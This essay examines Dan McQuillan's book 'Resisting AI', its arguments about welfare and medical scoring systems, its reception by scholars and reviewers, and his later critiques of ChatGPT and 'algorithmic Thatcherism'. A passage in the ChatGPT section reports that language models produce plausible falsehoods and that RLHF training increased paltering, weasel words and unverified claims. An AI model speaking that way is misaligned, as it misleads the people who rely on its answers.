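# The Influence of Dan McQuillan's "Resisting AI" on Critical AI Studies and Activism

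## What "Resisting AI" argues

*Resisting AI: An Anti-fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence* is a book by Dan McQuillan, a computing lecturer at Goldsmiths, University of London. McQuillan argues that the public should resist the use of AI by governments and companies to sort people, because attempts to make it fairer will fail. Open Library gives the publication date as 15 July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so chatbots hardly appear in the book. Most of its examples are systems that score and classify people for welfare offices, police forces, pharmacies and employers.

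McQuillan has a doctorate in experimental particle physics from Imperial College London, according to Goldsmiths' *Resisting AI* notice. He was Amnesty International's Director of E-communications before he became an academic, according to openDemocracy's *Dan McQuillan* profile. When the book came out, he was Lecturer in Creative and Social Computing at Goldsmiths. Platform.coop lists him as Senior Lecturer in Critical AI.

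Critical AI studies is research, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, that treats AI as a product of politics, labour and institutions as well as a technique. Offert and Dhaliwal (2025), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, count media studies, philosophy, history and gender studies among the disciplines that contribute to it. They complain that its scholars share no method and keep using whatever methods they used before. McQuillan's book also draws on several disciplines, combining feminist philosophy of science, political theory and labour history with a physicist's account of the statistics.

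### From a statistical pattern to a disposable person

In *Resisting AI*, McQuillan uses "AI" to mean an "apparatus" made up of the computation, the institutions that use it, and the assumptions about people that come with both. His technical reference point is deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large datasets. But he also includes older scoring systems without machine learning, as precursors, and extends the argument to any later system that offers statistical optimisation as an answer to a social problem. This breadth weakens the argument in places, because some of his cases show what a simpler algorithm did, and the reader has to accept that deep learning would do the same or worse.

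The book's argument is a series of linked steps, and McQuillan's example of NarxCare illustrates most of them. NarxCare is a US analytics platform that gives doctors and pharmacists an Overdose Risk Score for each patient to warn of possible opioid misuse. In *Deep Learning and Human Disposability*, an article he adapted from the book, McQuillan (2022) uses it to show how a supposed harm-reduction tool ends up excluding people.

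The chain starts with how such scores are produced. *Towards an anti-fascist AI* (McQuillan, 2019) compares machine learning to drawing a straight line through scattered points so that the sum of the squared distances between the points and the line is as small as possible. A classifier does something similar on a larger scale. Engineers turn each case into a list of numbers, supply past cases with known outcomes, and define a function that measures how far the model's answers are from those outcomes. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to minimize that measure. The result is a boundary, and each new person is classified by which side they fall on. McQuillan's *Deep Bureaucracy and Autonomist AI* adds that the last layers of a neural network turn its results into values between zero and one that sum to one, so some label always ranks highest, however poor the correlations behind it.

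This procedure does not establish why two things occur together. Vets often prescribe opioids and benzodiazepines for sick dogs and write the prescriptions in the owner's name, so the owner's record resembles that of someone collecting drugs. McQuillan reports that, as a result, hospitals and doctors have refused painkillers to people with endometriosis and other serious conditions.

McQuillan thinks fixing the data would leave the main fault in place. He told an audience in 2019 that people usually complain about algorithms' false positives, but the deeper problem is that somebody has imposed a single idea of what is best and ranked people by it. Even if NarxCare accounted for the dogs, it could still treat past sexual abuse as a predictor of addiction, as he reports it does, and abuse survivors could still lose their medication because of it. A defender might reply that a statistical warning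 can be both true and useful, and that what the doctor does with it is a separate matter. McQuillan thinks the institutions around the score connect the two.

After the financial crash of 2008, public bodies had to meet rising demand with smaller budgets. McQuillan argues that AI offered them a cheap way to ration at scale by deciding who gets a benefit and who gets investigated. Dutch officials used an algorithm called SyRI to list suspected benefit and housing fraudsters, and he notes that they ran it only on poor neighbourhoods. He sees all this as "an upgrade to the existing bureaucratic order" (quoted in Stürmer and Carrigan's 2023 review, *Resisting AI*). Doctors and pharmacists in the US are under institutional pressure to use NarxCare. Many states require them to use such databases or face professional sanctions, and the system also analyses their own prescribing.

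To describe the official who applies the score, McQuillan borrows from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who called the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann thoughtless. In *Non-Fascist AI*, McQuillan (2019) takes thoughtlessness to mean an inability to criticise instructions, a lack of reflection on their consequences, and a faith that the ordering is correct. He argues that AI spreads this condition because its output carries scientific authority and nobody can translate the calculation back into reasons. According to George's (2024) review, *Resisting AI*, the book links such thoughtlessness to "administrative violence".

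NarxCare only partly fits this step. The case is good evidence that institutions can make a score difficult to overrule, but poor evidence of how carefully people think when they go along with it. A doctor who refuses a prescription because the state might discipline her may have thought hard about the decision.

Next, exceptions to ordinary rights multiply. McQuillan takes the idea of a "state of exception", the suspension of normal law in an emergency, from the German jurist Carl Schmitt and the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben. He argues that automated scores create small, partial versions of it, and his model is the no-fly list, which can keep someone off a plane on suspicion alone, without explanation or appeal. The patient whom a hospital turns away is in a similar position because no court has ruled against her and nobody can show her the grounds for the decision. McQuillan writes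 that such decisions have the force of law "without being of the law". He uses the term "AI violence" for the harm done when automated classification cuts people off from work, credit, care or benefits.

The last step is the most serious claim and has the least support. "Necropolitics" is the philosopher Achille Mbembe's word for the power to decide who may live and who is left to die. McQuillan argues that once scores are used to allocate scarce resources, a bad score starts to look like a fact about the person rather than the budget, and neglecting that person becomes acceptable. McQuillan's evidence comes from the Covid-19 pandemic in the UK. Guidelines in the first wave classed patients with autism or learning disabilities as "frail", which lowered their priority for ventilators, and some doctors sent blanket do-not-resuscitate notices to disabled people.

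But people made those decisions without AI. McQuillan himself reports that the hundreds of AI tools for predicting infection and severe illness made no real difference. The pandemic shows that the state was prepared to rank lives, but AI's role in such ranking is a forecast, which he writes mostly in the future tense. His account of NarxCare doesn't establish that role either. It documents people in pain without medicine, but not deaths.

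### What "anti-fascist" claims

McQuillan anticipates a misreading of his subtitle and writes in the introduction that "it's not saying that AI is fascist". He uses the historian Roger Griffin's definition of fascism as "palingenetic ultranationalism", a promise of rebirth for a nation defined by ethnicity rather than citizenship. According to the histories he draws on, fascism becomes a serious force when a crisis looks too deep for ordinary politics and when existing elites decide that they need fascists to keep their position. He argues that AI suits both conditions because it separates people into classes, which serves a politics of "us and them", and because institutions adopt it as a remedy for crises whose causes they would rather not address. He calls the resulting drift "fascization", a series of solutions that each move toward fascism.

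McQuillan also briefly proposes a mechanism, writing that AI amplifies the same social contradictions that fascism "will claim to solve". Stürmer and Carrigan consider this his most original idea on the subject and regret that he doesn't develop it. In a hypothetical example, a welfare office cuts claims using a risk score from software that has no fascist ideas built into it. Money is still short, more people go without, and the score has already divided claimants into the deserving and the undeserving. A fascist party can now promise to end the shortage by getting rid of the undeserving.

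In a 2022 ResearchPod interview, *Developing AI for an anti-fascist future*, McQuillan gave the example of the US retailer Target, which had inferred which customers were pregnant from purchases such as lotion and cotton buds. After the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, the same kind of inference could help build a criminal case against a woman whose pregnancy did not come to term.

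This claim is weaker than "AI is fascist" and harder to refute, because it does not predict that any particular system will lead to authoritarian government. The best evidence against it would probably be scoring systems that cash-strapped agencies used widely, and for years, to find people who were owed help. McQuillan is less careful elsewhere. He calls Eichmann's kind of thoughtlessness "a form of everyday fascist thinking" in the 2019 chapter, and he describes as fascist any logic that starts with the most vulnerable when it sets out to optimise a population. Readers therefore have some grounds for believing that he thinks AI is fascist.

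### Why councils and not codes

In the 2019 chapter, McQuillan dismisses AI ethics as a "PR exercise" that calms the public while industry carries on. He takes law more seriously, but he thinks rules against unfair treatment presuppose a level playing field and so leave legal injustices untouched. Removing bias from datasets leaves the sorting in place. He also puts little trust in a "human in the loop", a person who checks the machine's output, because he expects that person to yield to the "institution-in-the-loop". With NarxCare, a code of ethics might oblige the vendor to publish its principles, and a court might forbid a variable that stands in for race, but doctors would still have a duty to consult the score.

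McQuillan may dismiss the law too quickly. Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2024) objects in the review *Resisting AI* that, at the time of writing, fear of lawsuits under EU data protection rules had largely kept Meta from launching Threads in Europe. Such litigation does not address the causes of poverty, but it can stop a deployment, which is much of the purpose of resistance.

McQuillan's alternative begins with feminist standpoint theory, which he takes from writers such as Donna Haraway and Sandra Harding. It holds that all knowledge comes from some social position and that people at a disadvantage can often see things that those in charge miss. He combines this with an ethics of care, which starts from people's dependence on one another. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter he wrote during the pandemic, McQuillan would ask first whether a system adds to the burden of care or deepens neglect,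 and only later how well it scores on a dataset. For NarxCare, that would mean starting with the endometriosis patient and asking why her pain goes untreated.

McQuillan proposes organising through people's councils, which he defines as collective bodies that decide by consensus, give every participant an equal voice and recognise all standpoints. Councils would join in federations from below. The people a system affects would attend in person rather than send representatives, and they would question its results and reconsider what problem it was meant to solve. Workers' councils would do the same inside workplaces, including technology companies, where he saw a beginning in staff protests at Google, Amazon and Microsoft. His existing example is Rojava, the autonomous region in north-eastern Syria, which governs itself partly through councils.

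The industrial precedent is the Lucas Plan. In 1976 shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, a British arms manufacturer, asked their members what else the factories could make. The workers designed wind turbines, hybrid power packs and electric cars, but management turned the plan down despite international support for it. In the ResearchPod interview McQuillan says he would call the stewards' organisation workers' councils, and he values the plan because people on the shop floor redefined what their skills were for. The plan is a better example of workers imagining alternatives than of workers gaining power, since the owners kept the decision. The book is also vague about what a rebuilt technology would do. In his review *Resisting AI*, Schneider quotes the book's demand that AI "replace optimization with commonization" and remarks that McQuillan reveals little of what would follow.

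### From the 2019 talk to the book

Most of the book's argument was in place by 1 April 2019, when McQuillan spoke at the launch of a network called All Access AI at Goldsmiths. The text of the talk is a few pages long and includes austerity, Arendt, the overlap with far-right politics, standpoint theory, care, people's councils and the Lucas Plan. Some parts are older. McQuillan had already used the title "Algorithmic States of Exception" for a 2015 article. The link to necropolitics is missing from both the talk and the chapter that grew out of it the same year. It appears in the pandemic chapter, where McQuillan predicts that AI will become "fully necropolitical" after Covid-19.

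McQuillan's emphasis also shifted between 2019, when he proposed developing an anti-fascist AI, and 2022, when he titled his book *Resisting AI*. In the closing chapters, though, he still looks for a technology that communities could remake for the common good. Campaigners who want to abolish these systems can find support in the book, as can designers who want to rebuild them.

### What counts as influence

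McQuillan takes so many of his ideas from other writers that a work's resemblance to his book is weak evidence of influence. An author who writes about AI and necropolitics may have drawn directly on Mbembe, and one who writes about bureaucratic thoughtlessness may have read only Arendt. It helps to separate three grades of influence. A mention names McQuillan or the book where another critic's name would serve equally well. A substantive use relies on one of his concepts or arguments, so the work would have to change without it. A changed decision is something that a person or group would not have done without the book.

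McQuillan and Megson-Smith (2023), writing on the publisher's blog a year after publication, give an example close to each grade of influence. The band 65 Days of Static recommended the book, which is a mention. A worker at a digital agency in Malmö used its arguments in a presentation to small businesses and entrepreneurs, which is a substantive use. The I4C Center for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights in South Asia told McQuillan that the book had greatly influenced how it was set up, which comes closest to a changed decision. However, this is McQuillan's own report, on a site that exists partly to sell the book, and he doesn't say what the centre would have done without him.

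## Use in scholarship and teaching

Citation counts are easier to check than an author's own account of his influence, but they give passing mentions the same weight as substantive uses. On 18 May 2026, Rankless' *Dan McQuillan*, a profile built on the open bibliographic database OpenAlex, listed 546 citations for all his work. The site splits *Resisting AI* across at least four records, with 33, 3, 2 and 1 "indexed" citations, or 39 in total. A citation is indexed only if someone else has already cited the citing paper, so the figure misses much of the recent use. McQuillan's full total of 546 is a little more than twice his indexed total of 241. If the same ratio holds for the book, its full count is about 90.

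A natural comparison is Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021), on the natural resources and human labour that AI consumes. Rankless' *Kate Crawford* gives no separate citation count for that book, so there is no reliable like-for-like comparison. All her work together had about 17,800 citations on 30 May 2026, some 33 times McQuillan's total. She has 109 listed works to his 16, and averages about five times as many citations per work. Part of her total comes from a 2012 article on big data, published ten years before *Resisting AI*.

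The book is not McQuillan's most cited work in the index. "Data Science as Machinic Neoplatonism" (2017) has 50 citations, "People's Councils for Ethical Machine Learning" (2018) has 34, and "Algorithmic States of Exception" (2015) has 31. These articles have had longer to be cited, but they also contain two of the book's main ideas, so a scholar can cite McQuillan on councils or states of exception without having read the book. The index also contains mistakes, such as crediting him with a 1984 article on urban upgrading and historic preservation that is probably by a namesake.

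### What citing authors take from him

Seven works published between 2023 and 2025 give some idea of how scholars use McQuillan's work. The sample is not representative, because searching for his name favours works that discuss him in the text over those that only list him in their references. Two borrow a concept or an argument from him, and five cite him to support a general claim. None sets out to criticise him, and almost all the criticism comes from reviewers.

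*Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (Mollema, 2024) borrows the most from *Resisting AI*. Mollema asks what it would mean to decolonise AI and draws his answer from Achille Mbembe, the philosopher behind "necropolitics": people should take down the political, ecological and epistemic borders that AI builds or reinforces. To show that AI does colonial harm, he uses a typology of violence from McQuillan's book. Administrative violence occurs when governments hand decisions about people's lives to a system. Epistemic violence occurs when a distant authority's categories define a group, as when a system misgenders someone or profiles them by race. Hermeneutic violence occurs when data override a person's own account of her situation.

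McQuillan's typology helps Mollema answer an objection. Some scholars see a clear break between historical and digital colonialism because the latter lacks brutal physical violence. Mollema calls this laughable. He points out that armies and police forces already use AI, and he argues that a government that can identify you, lock you up or disqualify what you know does you grave violence, even if extracting the data maims nobody. His reply works only if violence includes more than physical injury, and the typology gives him a basis for that broader definition. This is a substantive use of McQuillan's work, since Mollema would have to rebuild this part of the paper without it.

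Mollema changes McQuillan's ideas slightly. AI violence, in McQuillan's sense, always excludes someone from something. Mollema defines administrative violence as the outsourcing of the decision, which would also cover a system that wrongly approved everyone's claim. In a footnote, he mentions people's councils as an example of "reverse tutelage", in which people affected by AI teach its developers how to build and use it. McQuillan wanted the councils to have much more power than this and make the decisions themselves.

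Lysen and Wyatt worked on a four-year project about AI in radiology and pathology, and the grant proposal had promised to engage patients. In *Refusing participation* (2024), they use their emails to each other to ask whether such engagement makes AI any more responsible. They take from McQuillan a warning against "watered-down forms of engagement" such as citizens' juries. The important decisions may lie outside the question that the organisers put to a jury, even if the process looks democratic. This warning fits a hospital project well, since a panel of patients might discuss how an AI system should explain a scan when the hospital has already decided to buy it. Lysen and Wyatt also review several other critiques of participation, so their doubts do not depend on McQuillan.

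The other five rely on him less. Van Toorn and Soldatić (2024), in *Disablism, racism and the spectre of eugenics in digital welfare*, trace the data practices of today's welfare states back to eugenics, through child welfare, immigration and disability benefits. They name McQuillan and Tetyana Krupiy as critics concerned about AI that marks some groups as inferior or undeserving. More specifically, they credit McQuillan with the point that AI has an affinity with the "soft" eugenics by which welfare states put a value on lives. But they complain that work on automated decisions has paid little attention to disability, and they fill that gap with their own history, which does not depend on his work.

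Two of the citations are interesting mainly for their readership. Knowles and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance* (2023), cite the book on how profiling people from existing data reinforces itself. They presented it at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, where many researchers are trying to do what McQuillan thinks will fail. Williamson, in *The Social Life of AI in Education* (2024), quotes McQuillan's view that the calculations in the code are inseparable from their social context, and says the book makes "a powerful case" for resisting AI's effects on inequality. His article appeared in the *International Journal of Artificial Intelligence in Education*, whose readers include people who build AI for schools.

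Connolly (2024), in *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis*, also addresses computing academics, arguing that AI's problems are political and that codes of ethics will not settle them. Connolly quotes McQuillan's remark that "socially applied AI has a tendency to punch down", meaning that a statistical system's mistakes tend to harm less privileged people. Connolly also cites him for the general claim that employers use AI to extract as much value as possible from each worker, and supports it with five investigations of call centres, warehouses, labelling firms and gig work.

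Connolly defines AI as a combination of technical approaches, industrial infrastructures and social practices. This is very close to McQuillan's "layered arrangement of technologies, institutions, and ideologies", but Connolly cites Crawford and one other source for it rather than McQuillan. The resemblance could easily lead a reader to overestimate McQuillan's influence. Connolly uses Crawford's *Atlas of AI* again to explain how the technology industry gets and keeps its power.

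The most recent of the seven is Sramek and Yatani's *Research as Resistance* (2025). They criticise their own field, human-computer interaction, for feeding technology hype, and note that its main conference in 2024 included hundreds of papers on new applications of generative AI. They open their conclusion with McQuillan's call, in a 2023 essay on ChatGPT, to "reclaim the idea of socially useful production". Like McQuillan, they use the word "resistance", but they mostly mean better research by it, and none of the eight strategies they recommend to researchers comes from him. One strategy, taking an opaque technology apart to expose what goes into it, follows Crawford and Vladan Joler's study of the supply chain behind Amazon's Echo speaker. Sramek and Yatani also warn that researchers who refuse to engage with a technology may leave the discussion to its uncritical supporters.

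### What the reviewers disputed

The harshest scholarly review appeared in *Justice, Power and Resistance*, a journal from the book's own publisher. In *Healthily futile*, Selkälä (2022) accepts that many elements of AI are concerning but objects to McQuillan's "nightmarish visions of Big Brother". Selkälä argues that a critique should not rest on a caricature of AI, and finds McQuillan's "less of a theory and more of a Manifesto".

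The charge of caricature is weak as a complaint about the technology. Stürmer and Carrigan, who have serious objections of their own, call the book's explanations of machine learning "brilliantly clear". Selkälä's criticism is stronger on the consequences. McQuillan writes that AI's states of exception threaten to make "the virtual camp" a permanent feature of algorithmic decisions. The camp is Giorgio Agamben's image for a place where the state has suspended the law and can do anything to the people inside. Patients who lost their painkillers because of their NarxCare scores suffered a real injustice, but their cases do not come near to justifying the word "camp".

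McQuillan and Megson-Smith responded to the other half of the complaint in 2023, writing that the book "isn't a programme or a manifesto" and that its role was to give people a language and some substance for convictions they already held. This is a poor defence, because manifestos do much the same. The book's cases provide a better one. McQuillan sets out the steps from statistical pattern to social neglect, and a reader can check each step against NarxCare or SyRI and find that some don't hold up. Manifestos can't usually be tested this way. Selkälä is right, though, that McQuillan is often more confident than his evidence warrants.

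Stürmer and Carrigan find McQuillan's link between AI and fascism "tenuous" because he rarely goes beyond an anti-fascist critique of bureaucracy that twentieth-century social theorists had already developed. They argue that by relying on this critique, he misses what is specific to the present technology, which his expertise equips him to explain.

McQuillan would answer by pointing to his disclaimer that he isn't calling AI fascist. Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2024), in *Dan McQuillan, Resisting AI*, accepts the disclaimer and reads the book as a warning about how AI's makers and users currently arrange the technology, the institutions and the ideology. This answers the crude version of the objection, but not the version from Stürmer and Carrigan, who want to know what AI can do that a hard-hearted office with paper files could not. McQuillan has continued to write on the subject. In January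 2025 he published an article in *Computer Weekly* that called the British government's AI plan "a gift to the far right", and Goldsmiths lists a co-written chapter from 2026 on digital technology, law and "a non-fascist life". A government plan is a better test case than a hypothetical one, but he still has to show that the far right gains from it.

Their other main objection is that the technical and political parts of the book do not connect. McQuillan joins them through a broad definition of AI, which asserts the connection without showing it. He comes closer to showing it where a specific property of the method causes a specific harm, as with the sick dogs' prescriptions in NarxCare. Elsewhere the connection is loose. His account of rationing under austerity, for example, would read much the same if the officials had used a points table on paper. The objection therefore holds if the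 book is read as an account of what is new in AI, but it is much weaker if the book is read as an account of what institutions do with scores.

The reviewers disagree most sharply about the final chapters. Stürmer and Carrigan call the language "frustratingly metaphysical" and find the alternatives nebulous. They wanted McQuillan to ask whether AI could help with decentralised coordination or a fairer allocation of resources. They think his advice instead amounts to "Don't do it", which they concede may be right but find intellectually unsatisfying. Cabello Fernández-Delgado considers these chapters the best part of the book because they add an ethics of care, mutual aid and new experiments in holding things in common. Schneider also has some doubts about whether the proposed assemblies would work. "Don't do it" is too blunt a summary, since McQuillan also hopes to rebuild the technology,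 but he never works through an example of the kind Stürmer and Carrigan ask for.

Cabello Fernández-Delgado is enthusiastic about the book but has two reservations. First, he defends European data protection law, adding that campaigners' lawsuits could themselves be a form of the collective care the book calls for. His example, Threads, was already out of date when the review appeared, because Meta had launched it in the EU a month earlier, in December 2023. The law had delayed the launch by about five months but had not prevented it.

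Cabello Fernández-Delgado also wonders whether critics should give up the term "artificial intelligence", since poorly paid people whom users never see do so much of the work. He proposes as a target the "artificial intelligentsia", computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's phrase for the technological elite. McQuillan sets aside the question of whether machines can be intelligent, which is probably reasonable for his purposes. Welfare offices buy these systems under the name of AI, and people who want to oppose the purchase need to use the same name. Cabello Fernández-Delgado partly concedes this, admitting that a call to action against Michel Foucault's "governmentality" would be less compelling.

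David Golumbia's 2023 review in the first volume of *Critical AI* was also favourable. Golumbia notes that McQuillan extends the familiar criticism of AI's effects on jobs to necropolitics, and that his short history of machine learning includes "hidden and undercompensated labour". Like Stürmer and Carrigan, he observes that McQuillan is more interested in social effects than in technical details. George goes further and calls the book "one of the seminal works" against the idea that AI is neutral, though a reviewer's praise two years after publication is weak evidence that the book influenced other work.

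The book's admirers do not claim that most of its criticism was new. Cabello Fernández-Delgado writes that readers could already find most of it scattered through academic articles and activist projects, and he values the book as an "almost encyclopedic" summary. This breadth may explain why so many authors cite it for general points and turn to more specialised work when they need a method or a detailed case.

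### Teaching and the university

Direct evidence of classroom use is more limited than the evidence from citations. McQuillan and Megson-Smith report that Isabelle Sylvestre, a French film director and sociologist, was using the book with her journalism students. This evidence again comes from McQuillan himself, and it leaves open whether the students read the whole book or a few pages, and whether they also read any critics of it.

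Computing, the subject McQuillan teaches, has little room in its curriculum for a book like his. Connolly notes that the 2023 curriculum recommendations of the ACM, the main professional body for computer scientists, give 6.7% of core teaching hours to society, ethics and the profession, almost double the hours of ten years earlier. Teachers who want to use those hours for a political critique of computing also have many other models to choose from, in a movement that others started and McQuillan joined. Connolly lists eleven, including "justice-centered", "liberatory" and "abolitionist" computing, and credits none to McQuillan.

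He has said more about what AI does to universities themselves. In 2023 he published a conversation with Juliane Jarke and Teresa Cerratto Pargman in the journal *Postdigital Science and Education*. The conversation's title is a call for educators to go "all in on what we really believe education should be about". Rankless lists seven indexed citations for it. In June 2025 he gave a seminar titled "The role of the University is to resist AI", basing his argument on the work of Ivan Illich, a twentieth-century critic of schools, hospitals and other large institutions.

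Illich held that a tool or institution can grow past the point where it helps people and begin to defeat its own purpose. One sign of this is what he called a radical monopoly, in which a product changes the surroundings so much that people can no longer meet a need without it. He thought cars had done this by spreading cities out until walking was no longer practical. He contrasted such products with "convivial" tools, which people can use for their own purposes without becoming dependent on the supplier or on experts. For a university, this raises the question of whether students and teachers could still read, write and judge one another's work without AI after a few years in which everyone around them had used it for these tasks.

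Critics could object that graduates will need to know how to use AI, and that a university which refuses it lets them down. By Illich's reasoning, if nobody can get a job without the product, the monopoly already exists and the university has helped to build it. That is a reasonable criticism of the institution, but it is little help to a student who has to find work next summer. A university could also compromise by teaching students to use AI in some courses and keeping it out of others. To reject that compromise, McQuillan would need evidence that limited use tends to become dependence.

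Illich is also an awkward ally for defenders of universities. In *Deschooling Society* (1971) he accused educational institutions of making people believe that they could learn only from certified teachers. His followers now make much the same complaint about AI. McQuillan, however, seems to want a different kind of university more than he wants to protect the present one. Goldsmiths lists his 2026 chapter "AI and the counter-university". He had earlier read from *Resisting AI* at a London nightclub for Antiuniversity, which brings critical thinking from universities to a wider public. McQuillan and Megson-Smith report that he expected an audience already hostile to AI, and that many questions came from people who began by saying they were data scientists.

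McQuillan was already drawing on Illich six years before *Resisting AI*. The title of his 2016 article, "Algorithmic paranoia and the convivial alternative", uses Illich's word "convivial". The seminar continues that line of thought, and lecturers who take up its argument may owe more to Illich than to the book.

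## ChatGPT, "algorithmic Thatcherism" and AI scepticism

McQuillan extended the argument of *Resisting AI* to chatbots in *We come to bury ChatGPT, not to praise it* (2023), which he posted on his blog on 6 February, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argues that a program that writes essays belongs in the same category as programs that score benefit claimants. VICE republished the piece as "ChatGPT Is a Bullshit Generator Waging Class War", and a small press published it as a pamphlet. Four days after the original post, his publisher's blog ran a version that also covered Bard, Google's new chatbot.

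### From welfare scores to chatbots

McQuillan calls ChatGPT a "bullshit generator" because it is trained to predict the missing words in sentences, and the training rewards likely words whether or not the sentences are true. He argues that it becomes more harmful as it improves, because its mistakes get harder to spot and people trust it more. He adds that trust in machine learning also leads officials to kick in a single mother's door after an algorithm has marked her as a probable fraudster.

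That last link is weak, because an official who trusts a fraud score has power over somebody else, while a student who trusts a chatbot mostly harms himself. The publisher's version partly addresses this by predicting that chatbots will do damage in health, education and welfare, where institutions would use them on other people.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used the phrase before McQuillan did, in *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, about a week after ChatGPT's release. They took their definition from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom bullshit is speech that aims to persuade without regard for the truth. In late January, Narayanan told the journalist Julia Angwin that others were using the term too (Angwin, 2023, *Decoding the Hype About AI*). Scholars who call chatbots bullshitters may therefore not have taken the idea from McQuillan. *The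 Polite Liar* (2025) traces it through Frankfurt and several academic papers, though *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) lists McQuillan's essay among other press articles about ChatGPT.

He was more original about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers more like those that human raters prefer. OpenAI presented this as a way to make ChatGPT more helpful and less toxic. McQuillan wrote that it only "makes for a better brand of bullshit", and that it depended on workers in Kenya who earned $2 an hour labelling obscene material. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested language models for empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, and found that RLHF increased all four. This is good support for his remark, though a model can be indifferent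 to truth and still be very capable.

McQuillan argues that governments and companies spend billions on AI because they want technologies "good enough to replace human workers" or, more importantly, to make their jobs insecure. The software need not match the worker, since the threat of replacement alone can hold down pay. He mocks commentators who expected ChatGPT to cut workloads rather than staff. Bjarnason (2023), a web developer, chose to quote the line about replacing workers in *We come to bury ChatGPT, not to praise it*, a note from the day the essay came out.

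In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2025) describes a freelance writer who produced almost all of a 64-page summer supplement for the publisher Hearst. Its reading list recommended books that did not exist. Doctorow thinks nobody could have done that much work without AI, and that the writer's real job was to take the blame for its errors. But he also describes running a transcription model on his own laptop to find a half-remembered quotation in 30 hours of podcasts. He was happy with the result because he had decided how to use the model. McQuillan rejects this distinction between AI imposed on workers and AI they choose how to use. In *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI*, he denies that the harms are just "nasty applications of an otherwise productive technology". Doctorow's podcast search is a fairly ordinary counterexample,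 and McQuillan's only good answer to it is the energy and labour that went into training the model.

"AI Realism" is McQuillan's name for the belief that ChatGPT is here to stay and people must learn to live with it. He adapted it from "capitalist realism", the cultural theorist Mark Fisher's term for the sense that no alternative to capitalism is imaginable. *It's Not Time to Chat with AI, But to Resist it* (2023), in the magazine HOLO, quoted the passage the day McQuillan published it. McQuillan wants critics to stop mentioning AI's potential for good for the sake of balance, since he considers the benefits "still speculative" and the harms proven. The concept is useful against people who present a purchasing decision as inevitable. But it conflates expecting chatbots to last with giving up, and someone can expect them to last and still fight over who owns them.

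### The charge against AGI and longtermism

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the industry's term for AI with the breadth of human intelligence. McQuillan calls the concept inseparable from the hierarchy of intelligence that supported ideas of innate supremacy under colonialism. In *Predicted benefits, proven harms*, published four months later, McQuillan (2023) traced the concept to the history of IQ and the eugenics movement. He makes a similar charge against longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a central moral priority. In his account, longtermists treat the vulnerability of millions of ordinary people as insignificant compared with a future in space.

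He had some evidence for this. In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on GPT-4's abilities. It took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 academics signed in 1994. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote the statement during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, and it also asserts that average IQ differs between racial groups.

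People worried about AI safety reply that their argument does not depend on this history. By intelligence they usually mean a system's ability to reach its goals in many different settings, and they are comparing machines with people, not one group of people with another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a more intelligent system is not necessarily morally better. This view is close to the opposite of the colonial assumption that superior intelligence brings a right to rule. They worry about a machine that plans better than people do and has different goals.

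They also don't need longtermism. Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, points out that somebody who expects a catastrophe within a few decades has reason enough to prevent it to save people already alive, including the poor.

This reply rebuts the claim that fear of AGI is eugenics under another name, because the origin of a concept cannot settle whether a machine would be dangerous. The reply does not address McQuillan's other complaint, that talk of existential risk "sucks attention from everyday harms". That is an empirical claim about where newspapers, funders and ministers direct their attention, and he offers no evidence for it.

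### "Thatcherism in computational form"

McQuillan gave the economic half of this argument a better slogan in his late 2023 blog post "AI as Algorithmic Thatcherism". Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister from 1979 to 1990, sold state industries and broke the power of the unions. Belshaw quotes the post at length in *A vector for deciding who is disposable*.

McQuillan argues that large models need so much computing power and data that very few companies can train them. When a school or hospital comes to depend on such a model, control passes to one of those companies, which he calls "privatisation by the back door". Employers then use AI's "shoddy emulation of real tasks" as an excuse to cut jobs, and the state fills gaps in public services with software instead of the staff they need. Welfare claimants fare worst, because machine learning amplifies the punishment of the poor. Combined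 with populist politics, the ranking of people becomes "another vector for deciding who is disposable", which restates the book's argument about necropolitics. He expected no help from a Labour government because of the Tony Blair Institute's influence, and looked to workers and communities instead.

Best of AI's *AI as Algorithmic Thatcherism*, a short summary on an aggregator site, adds that McQuillan compares AI to fast fashion, with its sweatshops and environmental damage. He also calls AI a "shock doctrine", Naomi Klein's term for using a crisis to force through changes that voters have not debated.

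The argument that cost leads to control has held up well in Britain. In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) writes that the British state depends on models from the US and China, and reports that text from a language model has already entered an act of parliament. But the dependence is partly a choice. In *The UK government and artificial intelligence*, Rowlands (2025) notes that the government's AI plan does not specifically mention open-source models, which would leave a country freer to develop its own systems. A ministry that ran an open model on its own machines would avoid much of the back-door privatisation, though its staff could still lose their jobs.

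The comparison with Thatcher is also slightly inaccurate. Rowlands describes a government that declares data centres a matter of national interest and limits planning objections to them, in the hope of growth. That is industrial policy, which Thatcher distrusted. The slogan describes what McQuillan expects to happen to workers and public services better than what ministers think they are doing.

### Who repeated the phrase

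Most people who have used "algorithmic Thatcherism" were quoting McQuillan by name. HOLO did so in November 2023, under the headline *Dan McQuillan Refutes AI as Algorithmic Thatcherism*, although he was asserting the comparison. In *Links*, Hidde, who blogs about web design and accessibility, quoted three sentences from the post after finding it through another web designer, Ethan Marcotte. McQuillan reused the line "AI is Thatcherism in computational form" in *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI*, for the *Scottish Left Review*.

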